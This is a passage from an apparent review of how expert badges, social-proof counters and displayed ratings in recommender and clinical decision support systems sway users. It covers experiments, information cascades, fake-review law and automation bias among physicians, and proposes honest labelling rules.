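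The shares also have to hold for the suggestions that users see. A recommender that already uses lab results will filter out most drugs that are wrong for obvious reasons. When its top suggestion is wrong, the cause may well be particular to the patient, such as an old allergy missing from the record. A panel that judged the drug in general would have endorsed it just as readily in those cases, so even an excellent panel's badge can be almost useless for telling whether the top suggestion is right.

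Two endorsements count for more than one if the experts judged independently. Two generous experts from the middle row would together raise the probability from 50% to 69%. If the second expert only read the first one's verdict and agreed, the probability should stay at 60%, where the first endorsement put it.

### Experiments with expert cues

Gkika and Lekakos (2014), in *The persuasive role of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tested all six of Cialdini's principles, including authority. They recruited 148 people through social media and asked each to rate 20 films from 1 to 5, or to rate their intention to watch any film they hadn't seen. The system then recommended an unseen film that the person had little intention of watching, and the person rated it again with each of six one-line explanations. The researchers had written 30 such lines, and 17 experts in information systems and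 marketing judged how well each fitted its principle.

The authority line was "The recommended movie won 3 Oscars!" The social proof line was that 87% of users in the survey had given the film four or five stars. The other lines were about a friend returning an earlier recommendation, Facebook friends who liked the film, a cinema run of about two weeks, and how the film might change the person's mind about its genre.

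Intention to watch rose on average, and authority and social proof raised it most. Both outperformed each of the other four lines (p < 0.001), and these differences would remain significant even after a strict correction for the 15 comparisons. The difference between authority and social proof was not statistically significant (p = 0.116). The paper gives no average ratings, so readers can't tell how large the effects were.

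Regression to the mean may explain part of the rise. If researchers pick the films that someone rated lowest, some of those ratings will be low partly by chance, and a second rating will tend to be higher. Suppose someone's ratings average 3 and two ratings of the same film correlate at 0.7. A film first rated 1 would then get 3 + 0.7 × (1 − 3) = 1.6 on average the second time, without any persuasion. Gkika and Lekakos report no second ratings made without a cue, so readers can't tell how much of the rise this effect explains.

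Regression to the mean should lift the ratings under all six lines about equally, so it doesn't explain why two lines did better than the rest. But the experiment used only one line for each principle, so it compared the lines themselves as much as the principles. For example, three Oscars are a more notable fact about a film than a two-week run in cinemas.

People who intend to watch a film may not watch it or enjoy it. In the Facebook music experiment, first ratings barely predicted later liking, so a stronger intention to watch may not indicate a better choice.

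The paper doesn't report whether the Oscar line was true, so we can't tell whether it misled people. Everyone saw the same sentence although the recommended film depended on their own ratings, so it was probably false for many of them. A real award would have been a decent reason to reconsider a film that someone had judged from its plot and cast. Gkika and Lekakos suggest that persuasive explanations can increase adoption even when the algorithm has made a poor match. Someone who accepts a poor match on a film site wastes an evening, whereas accepting one on the antibiotic screen would be over-reliance.

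Wang, Busljeta Banks and van Berlo (2024), in *In Thy Recommendation We Trust*, predicted that people would trust recommendations more with expert framing than with social proof. They showed 296 people (mean age 21) a chatbot's list of three restaurants, with an opening line that attributed the list either to experts or to other users. Trust did not differ significantly between the two framings (p = 0.329), and the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation.

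Wang and colleagues conclude that consumers will trust both versions equally, but their data do not establish this. With a sample of this size, the true difference could still be roughly a third of a standard deviation. Every participant also saw one of the two cues, so the study cannot show whether both cues raised trust or neither did.

The paper's check on whether people had noticed the framing also produced odd scores. On a scale from 1 (based on experts) to 7 (based on other users), the expert version averaged 3.64 and the social proof version 2.67. Taken literally, people thought the expert version relied more on other users than the social proof version did. Unless the paper describes the scale the wrong way round, the opening lines failed to convey what they were meant to, and the result is weak evidence about authority.

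A cue can also improve people's opinion of the adviser without changing their opinion of the advice. In *Trust-Related Effects of Expertise and Similarity Cues in Human-Generated Recommendations*, Kunkel, Donkers and colleagues (2018) told participants that a person in the next room was choosing films for them. An algorithm had picked every film, but the screen showed a 46-second wait while the person supposedly worked. Small arrows marked the imaginary person's expertise and similarity to the participant as high or low.

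The 88 participants noticed the arrows. Perceived expertise averaged 3.72 when both arrows pointed up and 2.76 when both pointed down (p = 0.006). Film ratings, however, averaged about 2.9 out of 5 and did not differ between the groups, though with about 22 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. A statistical model of the questionnaire answers linked perceived expertise to trust, but this doesn't show that the arrows created trust, because people in a generous mood may rate both highly.

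### "Human expert" and "AI" labels

Advice can sound authoritative without a badge. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote financial advice with the same facts, figures and recommendation in three styles: the neutral analysis of an AI assistant, the measured tone of a certified planner, and the chatty anecdotes of an online forum. Each of 285 American adults judged advice on four financial problems, with the correct source label, a wrong label or no label.

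When the advice was unlabeled, people rated the planner's style above the AI style on 8 of 10 measures. On how well the advice fitted the situation, the gap was 0.60 standard deviations. A team whose chatbot writes like a certified planner is therefore already using an authority cue, even without a badge.

Wrongly labelling the AI-style advice as coming from a planner or a forum raised its ratings for fit and overall quality by 0.42 standard deviations each, compared with no label. In a descriptive breakdown, the planner label alone raised both by 0.47. Two other results weaken the evidence that a false expert label makes advice more persuasive. The correct AI label also raised the rating for fit, by 0.40, so much of that gain may come from having any label. Wrong labels also raised people's willingness to follow the advice by 0.29, but this increase was not statistically significant.

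The expert label may also have made people less discerning. When the screen named an AI as the source, participants rated the planner's style as more readable and less likely to mislead than the AI style. When it named a planner, their ratings of the styles differed mostly in readability. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that people scrutinize advice labeled as coming from an AI but defer to advice labeled as coming from an expert. If so, an expert badge could make users worse at telling good advice from bad, as well as less cautious. However, this part of the analysis was exploratory, and every version recommended the same thing, so the study could not test whether participants would catch bad advice.

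In the master's thesis *Interplay of AI and Expert Advice* (Kounna, 2024), labelling the sources of recommendations made no difference to people's choices. Thirty participants each saw 120 pages, each showing a film poster, a recommendation from an AI and a recommendation from film experts, and decided whether to add each film to a watchlist. Some pages labelled the experts' recommendation "Editor's pick" and the AI's "Powered by AI". Participants followed 54.6% of recommendations with the labels and 54.8% without them.

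This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because many of the unlabelled pages carried explanations that revealed the source, such as "Based on critics' appreciation". When labels were present, participants' pupils did dilate slightly more, which Kounna interprets as greater mental effort, and their facial expressions were slightly more negative.

Agreement between the sources mattered much more. Participants adopted 69% of recommendations when the AI and the experts agreed and 32% when they conflicted. Following two sources that agree is sensible if each has examined the film separately, but an AI trained on critics' reviews will often agree with critics, so its agreement adds little. The results don't show which source people followed when the two conflicted, which a hospital would want to know before putting a specialist's verdict next to an algorithm's. The thesis also can't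 show whether participants followed the source that was right, because they all saw the same supposedly personal recommendations.

### Track records and brands

Users can learn how good a system is without a label if they find out quickly whether it was right. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) used songs that participants had rated about three months earlier. Before each ten-second excerpt, one of three systems predicted whether the listener would like it. The systems were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, but nobody told the listeners these rates.

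The 28 people in the analysis trusted the 80% system most and the 20% system least, and these differences had appeared by the first trust rating, after ten songs. But the predictions also changed how much people liked the music. On a nine-point scale, a "dislike" prediction lowered the ratings of songs they had liked by 0.78 points, and a "like" prediction raised the ratings of songs they had disliked by 0.55 points.

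The 50% system predicted "like" equally often for songs that people liked and songs that they didn't, so by Bayes' theorem its predictions should not have influenced anyone's ratings. The 20% system was as informative as the 80% one to anyone who knew to reverse its predictions. Yet the main analysis found no sign that a system's accuracy changed the influence of its predictions. A follow-up analysis, which compared ratings of the same songs across systems, found that "dislike" predictions lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more under the 80% system than under the 20% one, but found no such difference for "like" predictions. People clearly knew which system deserved less trust, but there is only weak evidence that this knowledge protected their judgement.

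Listeners also heard the song seconds after the prediction, whereas doctors often lack such quick feedback. Without it, experience is a poor guide to a system's accuracy, so someone has to audit the system and show the result on the screen, preferably for similar cases.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) offers some support for being this specific. It reviews research on users who face wrong answers from AI, and focuses on chatbots that answer on behalf of an organisation, such as an airline, a hospital or an employer. The review cites an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three domains. General warnings did worse. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference to how far medical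 students followed its diagnostic advice.

A respected logo may make people check less, but Blanchard and colleagues call the effect of a branded interface understudied, and their review includes no experiment that isolates it. They do point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also markets its tool, and that praising the tool as reliable or already vetted encourages users to skip the check that the disclaimer is meant to prompt.

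A brand gives users some idea of who may have to answer for a mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Knowing who is responsible is useful to a customer who wants compensation, but a doctor choosing a drug needs to know whether the answer is right.

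### What the label must state

Doctors can't read the share of poor items that a panel endorses from a badge, and most hospitals will not have measured it. The label should therefore give them what they need to estimate it:

- Who endorsed the suggestion. A name and a role let the doctor judge whether this person could have recognised a poor choice. "Specialists" might mean dermatologists.
- What exactly they endorsed. A review of the drug for adults with this infection supports the suggestion much better than a review of the drug in general or of the company's software.
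- On what evidence they did so. If the panel used the same data as the ranking, its endorsement adds little to the drug's place at the top. The date matters too, since bacteria become resistant.
- With what interest. Suppose that payment leads the strict expert to endorse 45% of poor drugs instead of 10%. The badge should then raise a 50% chance to 67%, not 90%.

It also helps to state how many drugs the panel reviewed and how many it endorsed. If half the drugs are good, the generous expert from the earlier example endorses 75% of all the drugs and the strict one endorses 50%. Endorsing a low share doesn't prove good judgement, because an expert could pick a few drugs at random. But a panel that has endorsed 39 of 40 drugs has told the doctor very little about any one of them.

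For the antibiotic screen, the badge might read: "Two infection specialists at this hospital reviewed this drug in March for adults with normal kidney function. They endorsed 12 of 40 drugs, based on published trials and local resistance data, and have no ties to the manufacturer." That is a lot to read beside every suggestion, so a shorter version could read "Hospital infection team, March: adults with normal kidneys", with the rest one click away. The short version must keep the limit on kidney function, because doctors need it to know when to ignore the badge.

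A team may be unable to write such a label, perhaps because nobody remembers who the specialists were, or because the specialists approved the project without ever seeing a list of drugs. In that case, the team should remove the badge.

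## Using social proof

A hospital that removes the specialists' badge from its antibiotic screen still has the line "87% of users accepted this". That percentage only reflects what doctors decided before anyone knew whether the drug had worked, and those doctors may have been looking at the same line when they clicked. Even so, the line seems safer than the badge because the software counted real clicks.

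### What the different forms record

An average rating comes from people who have used the item, so it can reflect how satisfied they were with it. It means little without the number of raters, since 4.8 stars from five buyers is weaker evidence than 4.6 from two thousand. A count of sales or downloads reflects choices people made before using the item, so it can be high even for a product that disappoints nearly everyone.

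Some social proof cues show users what "people like you" chose. In *E-Commerce Shopping Motivation and the Influence of Persuasive Strategies*, Adaji, Oyibo and Vassileva (2020) give "customers who bought this item also bought" as a common method. The system decides who counts as similar, and people who buy the same books may want different vacuum cleaners. When the cue is a friend's choice, users can judge for themselves whether that friend's taste is a useful guide.

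If peers using a workplace tool accepted a drug because the system suggested it, their acceptance rate partly reflects the system's own suggestions. This weakens what otherwise looks like the best form of social proof, since the peers are trained and do the same job.

### What people expect to persuade them

Alslaity and Tran (2021), in *Users' Responsiveness to Persuasive Techniques in Recommender Systems*, asked 279 people how strongly cues based on Cialdini's six principles would influence them. Participants read sentences such as "87% of users rated the recommended movie with 4 or 5 stars!" and scored each from −1 (negative effect) through 0 (no effect) to 5 (very strong positive effect). Social proof had the highest average, 3.03, and scarcity the lowest, 2.12. Commitment (3.0) and reciprocity (2.96) scored almost as high as social proof, so the order of these three means very little.

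The first-place ranking is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. When the paper splits the sample by gender or age, every group ranks reciprocity first, so the whole sample should too. The most likely explanation is that the rankings draw on different sets of sentences. In one part of the questionnaire, which wasn't about any particular kind of recommender, reciprocity meant free samples, gifts or free delivery, which most people like.

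Social proof ranked first for shopping and second for films, behind commitment, but its scores did not differ significantly between the two domains. The commitment cue for films, "This movie belongs to the kind of movies you enjoy watching", tells people why the film might suit them, so it may have scored highly more because people want reasons than because of commitment.

Asian participants scored every principle except liking higher than North Americans and Europeans did, and extraverts scored all six higher than introverts did. The higher-scoring groups may be easier to persuade, or they may just tend to give higher ratings. The European figures come from only 13 people. In a survey of 226 online shoppers, Adaji and colleagues found that shoppers who wanted social contact and immediate possession of their goods responded most to social proof, while those who wanted variety responded most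 to authority.

Such results are a limited guide to which cue a designer should show to whom. Alslaity and Tran's participants were predicting their own behaviour, since no system recommended anything to them. We also can't tell from their answers whether a cue would lead anyone to a better choice, because they had no good or bad items to choose between.

### What friends' names and crowds' choices do

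In the Facebook music experiment, Sharma and Cosley compared five forms of social proof. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after people listened.

| Line shown with the artist | Likelihood of checking the artist out | Liking after listening |
|---|---|---|
| A close friend's name and the number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |
| A close friend's name | 2.52 | 4.57 |
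| The number of all Facebook users | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| The number of friends | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| A random friend's name | 2.08 | 4.57 |

A line naming a close friend made people slightly keener to try an artist, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The comparison favours close friends a little, because the software could show such a line only for artists a close friend had liked, and those artists may have differed from the others to begin with. After listening, the groups did not differ significantly, so the most persuasive lines were no better at leading people to music they liked.

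Participants' comments help explain this. Some trusted a friend whose taste they knew. Others ignored the number of friends who liked an artist because their own taste rarely matched their friends'. One ruled out artists purely because of which friend had liked them, and admitted this may have been a mistake.

*To Switch or Not To Switch* (Zhu, Huberman and Luon, 2011) tested whether seeing other people's preferences can reverse a choice someone has already made. The 433 paid online participants chose one picture from each pair, either of babies for a product label or of loveseats for a friend's living room. They then saw some pairs again, with counts of how many other people had preferred each picture. The researchers had invented the counts, so they could show a majority against any participant's first choice.

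When about eleven other pairs came between the first choice and the repeat, the switching rate was 32.5%. In a control group that saw the repeated pairs without counts, it was 10.1%, so the counts account for roughly 22 percentage points. When the counts appeared immediately after the first choice, the switching rate was 14.1%. This condition had no control group of its own, but the lower figure fits the idea that people hold on to a choice they have just made.

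The invented majorities ranged from 2 to 1 up to 20 to 1. Majorities of 5 to 1 (83%) and 10 to 1 (91%) reversed more choices than the 20 to 1 majority, so "87% of users accepted this" falls in the range that swayed people most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people resist a crowd that seems to threaten their freedom, or that they want their own vote to count for more, but they tested neither explanation.

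People who took longer over their first choice were more likely to switch later. If doctors behave the same way, a counter will sway them most in difficult cases, where a general acceptance rate is least reliable. It is far from certain that they do, because the median participant spent about four seconds on each decision, and the decisions had no correct answer.

### How displayed ratings change people's own ratings

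A displayed rating can also change how people rate things they have already experienced. *Is seeing believing?* (2003), by Cosley and colleagues, had users of a film recommender re-rate films. Without a displayed prediction, their ratings were highly consistent. When the screen showed a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original one, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. Users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, but they could still be influenced by them.

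Those users were recalling films, and memories may be easy to influence. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided this problem by having 206 people watch something new. They all saw the same episode of a little-known situation comedy. Most also saw a rating of 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, presented as a recommender system's prediction of how they would rate the episode. The researchers had assigned these numbers at random.

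People who saw the number 4.5 before the episode rated it 3.48 on average, those who saw 1.5 rated it 2.78, and those who saw no number rated it 3.22. This is anchoring, in which a judgement stays too close to a number the person has just seen. The effect was about as large when the number appeared after the episode, so it can't depend on the number changing how people watch. It probably arises when people turn a vague impression into a rating.

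Another version of the screen described the system as in early development and its prediction as tentative. The gap between the high and low groups then shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 points and was no longer significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring depends on how reliable the system seems, and the journal article on this research, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, repeats that conclusion. This experiment supports the conclusion only weakly, because the two gaps do not differ significantly (p is about 0.19, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations). A designer therefore shouldn't count on a disclaimer to cancel the effect.

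The other two experiments used a real recommender system. In one, 197 people watched a television programme after seeing the system's actual prediction, a prediction the researchers had raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. Ratings were 0.40 points above the system's actual prediction when people had seen a raised one, and 0.12 points below it when they had seen a lowered one. In the other experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings shifted by about 0.35 points for each point the researchers shifted the prediction.

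Showing people the system's unaltered prediction made no detectable difference to their ratings in the television experiment. Ratings averaged 0.13 points above the prediction when people saw it and 0.14 above it when they didn't. Displaying a wrong prediction does harm because users report part of the system's error as their own opinion. If the effect were as large as the one found for jokes, a system that overrated an item by one star would get back a rating about a third of a star too high. Its error would then look like only 0.65 stars, and the system would use the inflated rating in the next user's prediction.

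In these experiments, the number shown was a prediction for one viewer. A crowd average may have a larger or smaller effect, but the same loop occurs if the displayed average influences the ratings that make up the next one.

### When each choice becomes the next person's cue

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed in 2006 how strongly such a loop can affect a market. More than 14,000 visitors to a music website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw no download counts. The researchers divided everyone else at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

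When listeners could see download counts, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. One song that ranked 26th in the group without counts came first in one group with them and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. For the songs in between, rank depended heavily on which listeners happened to arrive first.

In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor found that a single vote can influence later ones. On a social news site, they randomly gave some of about 100,000 new comments an "up" vote, gave others a "down" vote and left the rest alone. An added "up" vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. The "down" votes had no lasting effect, because other readers voted those comments back up.

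On that site, false unpopularity faded but false popularity lasted, even though readers could vote down as well as up. When a screen shows only acceptances, a doctor who refuses a suggestion cannot visibly offset a mistaken acceptance.

### How a thousand adoptions can carry the evidence of two

Following the crowd can produce this result even when everyone reasons correctly. Economists call the process an information cascade. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch gave one of the first formal accounts of it in 1992.

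Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new drug, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor has private evidence, such as experience with a few patients, that is right two times in three. Each can see what earlier doctors chose, but not their evidence. Each doctor's evidence doubles the odds of the conclusion it supports, because 2/3 ÷ 1/3 = 2.

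1. The first doctor has only a private signal and follows it. If this doctor adopts the drug, everyone can tell that the signal was favourable, and the odds that the drug is better become 2 to 1.
2. If the second doctor's signal is also favourable, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and this doctor adopts too. An unfavourable signal would bring the odds back to even, and a doctor at even odds is assumed to follow the private signal and refuse. A second adoption therefore reveals a second favourable signal.
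3. The third doctor sees two adoptions, which give odds of 4 to 1. An unfavourable signal halves them to 2 to 1, which still favours the drug. The third doctor adopts it whatever the private signal was.
4. The fourth doctor knows this, so the third adoption is no evidence of anything. The odds from watching others are still 4 to 1, and the fourth doctor adopts too. So does everyone after that.

The thousandth doctor sees 999 adoptions, but only the first two provide any information about whether the drug is better. The chance that it is better is still 80%, as it was after the second adoption. In one cascade in five, doctors adopt the worse drug, and later choices don't correct the error.

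If the same thousand doctors had decided without seeing each other's choices, about 667 would have picked the better drug, and the chance of a wrong majority would have been practically zero. Even ten independent choices would have been better evidence than the whole cascade. Seven adoptions and three refusals give odds of 2⁷⁻³, or 16 to 1.

The doctors in this model know that the later adoptions add little information. A real doctor may treat a thousand adoptions as a thousand independent opinions, and then even excellent evidence about the patient will seem weak by comparison.

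A cascade can also be fragile. Suppose a doctor has a negative result for the drug from a laboratory test that is right nine times in ten. The odds of 9 to 1 against the drug outweigh the 4 to 1 in its favour, so the doctor refuses it. That refusal gives later doctors new evidence if they can see it.

### A counter of colleagues' acceptances

On the antibiotic screen, even the first acceptances are less independent than in the model, because every doctor saw the suggestion before deciding. If the system relies on an outdated table of bacterial resistance, doctors who trust it will all make the same mistake. The counter then shows how many doctors accepted the suggestion, and the next doctor is likely to mistake their trust in the system for medical agreement.

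A workplace counter also gives people a motive to conform that has little to do with evidence, which is the wish for approval. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this from conforming in order to be right. In Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments, which began in the 1950s, people often gave an answer they could see was wrong after everyone else had given it. Zhu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 133 such experiments in which conformity averaged 25%. A junior doctor who knows that the department reviews the log may accept the usual drug to avoid explaining a refusal.

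As an invented example, suppose the system suggests the wrong drug for a certain kind of patient, and 40% of doctors would accept it on their own judgement. A counter shows what share of colleagues accepted the suggestion. Four doctors in ten follow the majority, and the other six judge for themselves. If the counter is above half, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of new responses are acceptances, which tends to keep it above half. If it is below half, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% are, which keeps it below. The same wrong suggestion can therefore end up with an acceptance rate of 64% or 24%, depending on chance in the early responses.

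### Rules for an honest counter

Social proof should count only independent judgements. In a counter of colleagues' choices, these are judgements that doctors made before they saw the suggestion or the counter. The hospital can collect them by asking doctors for a first judgement, or from doctors who work without the system. It should also count each doctor only once for each kind of case, since a doctor who accepts the same drug 200 times has still given only one opinion.

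*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting ratings for anchoring after they are collected is "very problematic", most likely because the effect varies so much across users and items. The paper recommends preventing the bias when the system collects the ratings, and its laboratory experiments found that some ways of displaying recommendations reduce anchoring more than others.

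An acceptance counter should show its denominator, because "87% of users accepted this" could mean 13 doctors out of 15 or 870 out of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 62% to 96% with 15 independent doctors and about 85% to 89% with 1,000. Like the badge, the counter should also state which patients it covers.

An interface that shows how many doctors refused a recommendation should also show their reasons. If 13% refused to prescribe a drug and most of them cited poor kidney function, that reason may be the most useful information on the screen. Unlike the percentage, it gives the doctor a specific fact to check. The reasons also show whether the refusals came from a few unusual patients or from a general problem with the drug.

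An interface that shows how often colleagues chose a drug should also show how often it worked, because doctors need both figures and the two can differ widely. The outcomes need a fair comparison, though. Doctors may send cultures to the laboratory mainly when patients aren't improving, so the tested cases may make the drug look worse than it is. If sicker patients tend to get a different drug, a simple comparison of recovery rates will make the drug given to healthier patients look better than it is.

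Delaying the counter until there are enough judgements makes it less likely that a few early clicks will steer everyone else. In the invented example, 40% of doctors would accept the wrong drug on their own. If the counter appears after five independent judgements, it has a 32% chance of starting with a majority for the wrong drug. After 50 judgements the chance is about 6%, and after 100 it is under 2%. Waiting can't help when most doctors would get the case wrong on their own.

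A message that followed these rules might read: "Before seeing the suggestion, 41 of 60 colleagues chose this drug for adults with this infection. Of the other 19, 11 cited kidney function. Cultures later confirmed the drug was active in 50 of 57 tested cases." A hospital that sees an infection only a few times a year will never collect 60 judgements, so its doctors are better off without a count for it.

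### What consumer law forbids

The EU, the UK and the US all ban fake reviews in consumer markets. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended from May 2022, prohibits traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements, and from misrepresenting genuine ones to promote a product. Traders may not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check, and they must tell consumers whether and how they check. A separate ban covers false claims that a public or private body has approved a product, which would apply to an invented specialists' badge on a consumer health app.

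The amending directive lists deleting negative reviews and transferring "likes" from one piece of content to another as examples of manipulation. A misleading popularity claim can therefore break the rules even if every review or like in it is real.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and reviews that hide an incentive since April 2025. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fake ones off their sites. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

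In June 2025, Amazon gave the authority formal undertakings to improve how it detects and punishes fake reviews. The undertakings also cover catalogue abuse, in which a seller attaches the reviews of a successful product to a different one. They followed an investigation that began in 2021 under the earlier law, and no court had ruled that Amazon broke that law.

In the US, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 prohibits fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-written ones. It also bans paying for reviews that must be positive or negative, and buying or selling fake followers or views to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. Popularity claims that the rule doesn't cover, such as an invented "87% of users accepted this", still fall under the general ban on deceptive practices. The EU and the UK also have general bans on misleading consumers.

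These consumer rules would rarely apply to a counter that a hospital shows to its own doctors, because the doctors aren't buying anything. If a software company quotes the 87% figure to sell its system to other hospitals, rules on misleading advertising between businesses may cover that claim. Inside the hospital, the quality of the counter depends mostly on the people who build and buy the system.

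## Protecting expert judgement

Hospitals have a legitimate reason to aim persuasive cues at their own doctors, who often don't do what the evidence supports. *Application of Nudges to Design Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Trinkley, Maestas Duran et al., 2025) cites an estimate that it takes 17 years for just 14% of effective practices to reach routine care. Its example is mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, drugs that help patients with a common form of heart failure live longer but that doctors still prescribe too rarely.

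### The case for nudging professionals

Clinical decision support software adds prompts and suggestions to a patient's electronic record. Many clinicians dislike it, partly because constant alerts wear them out. Trinkley and colleagues therefore propose building nudges into these tools, and several of their examples are persuasive cues. An alert might use authority by carrying the hospital's branding or naming the clinic leaders who recommend the action. It might also show how often colleagues take the action, or how the doctor ranks among them.

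The paper describes a method for choosing nudges but doesn't test whether they change prescribing. It uses a five-point scale of strength on which authority cues and norms score 2 and preselected options score 5. If these ratings are right, a badge or a counter on the antibiotic screen would give the hospital only a small gain in adherence to weigh against any harm.

*Employing Nudge Theory and Persuasive Principles with Explainable AI* (Erdeniz, Trang Tran and colleagues, 2023) brings nudges and persuasion into AI-based clinical tools. *Persuasive Visual Presentation of Prescriptive Business Processes* (Leemets, 2022) makes a similar case for office work, such as handling loan applications. Leemets argues that a system that recommends the next step is fully useful only if workers follow its recommendations, and that they may trust their intuition or experience instead.

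Leemets defines acceptance as willingly deciding on the basis of a recommendation "with or without agreeing" with it. Aiming for this kind of acceptance is harmless when the software suggests which clerk should take the next file, but bad when a loan officer thinks the system's assessment of an applicant is wrong, because the officer's disagreement may be the only sign of the error.

The case for nudging is strongest when the evidence is solid for a whole group of patients and the software can check for the exceptions. The heart failure drugs come fairly close to meeting both conditions. One of their main dangers is high potassium, which the software can detect from a blood test. But an old allergy that only the patient remembers isn't in the record, so a cue that discourages the doctor from asking about it removes a check that the software can't perform.

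### How a cue can weaken judgement

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) points out that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after their own first look at a case, whereas software can give its answer before they have looked. Suppose the software suggests the wrong antibiotic, with the specialists' badge and the 87% line beside it. A doctor who sees this first starts from that drug and checks whether anything is wrong with it, instead of asking what the patient needs.

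Gaube and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis on the screen can also lead physicians to look for features that fit it. When the screen suggests an antibiotic, a fever and a positive urine test may fit that drug, but if they fit the alternative equally well, they don't help the doctor choose between the two. The doctor can still become more confident with each such finding.

Experts may also mistake the system's agreement for confirmation. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error. Time pressure weakened this effect, so giving experts more time may not be enough to prevent it.

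The counter adds a social reason to accept. A doctor may take "87% of users accepted this" to mean that accepting is normal practice in the department. Refusing the drug then looks like a departure from professional standards, and the doctor may expect to have to defend that decision if the patient gets worse.

In an invented example, one of two drugs is right, and the doctor thinks the suggested one has a probability q of being right. The patient does best if the doctor refuses it whenever q is below 50%. But suppose a wrong refusal brings three times as much blame as a wrong acceptance. The expected blame is then 1 − q for accepting and 3q for refusing, so a doctor who wants to minimise blame refuses only when q is below 25%. When q is between 25% and 50%, this doctor accepts a drug they think is probably wrong.

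One of the nudges that Trinkley and colleagues list could make this worse. It requires clinicians to give a reason when they put off the recommended action, and displays that reason in the patient's chart to increase accountability. Clinicians who accept the recommendation don't have to give a reason, so only dissent takes extra effort and attracts attention. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students had to justify both acceptances and rejections, which made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones.

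### What wrong advice does to professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support.

Gaube and colleagues tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Every participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts produced all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

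Among the radiologists, 28% caught both wrong suggestions and another 28% caught neither. For the other physicians, the figures were 17% and 42%. So the radiologists diagnosed about half of the wrongly advised cases correctly, and the others about 38%. In both groups, accuracy was roughly 40 percentage points higher when the advice was right.

Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but followed it just as much. This is a good reason not to rely on surveys of how sceptical doctors feel to predict whether they will follow bad advice.

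The study had no group without advice, so we can't tell how many of these errors the advice caused. Some X-rays were hard to read anyway, because the abnormalities were behind the heart or at the tips of the lungs, where doctors often miss them.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists graded correctly.

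| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misread more than half of the cases in which the system's advice was wrong. These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in 30% of cases. But a more accurate system also gives its users more reason to stop checking.

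More recent trials have found smaller losses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

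Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so if the errors caused the whole difference, scores on the three flawed cases were about 28 points lower. The training did not prevent this loss, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had received it.

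*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that inaccurate AI advice made clinicians' treatment decisions worse than those they made without it. Clinicians treated more patients who didn't need treatment and missed more who did. Letting the system withhold some of its predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, though clinicians then undertreated more patients.

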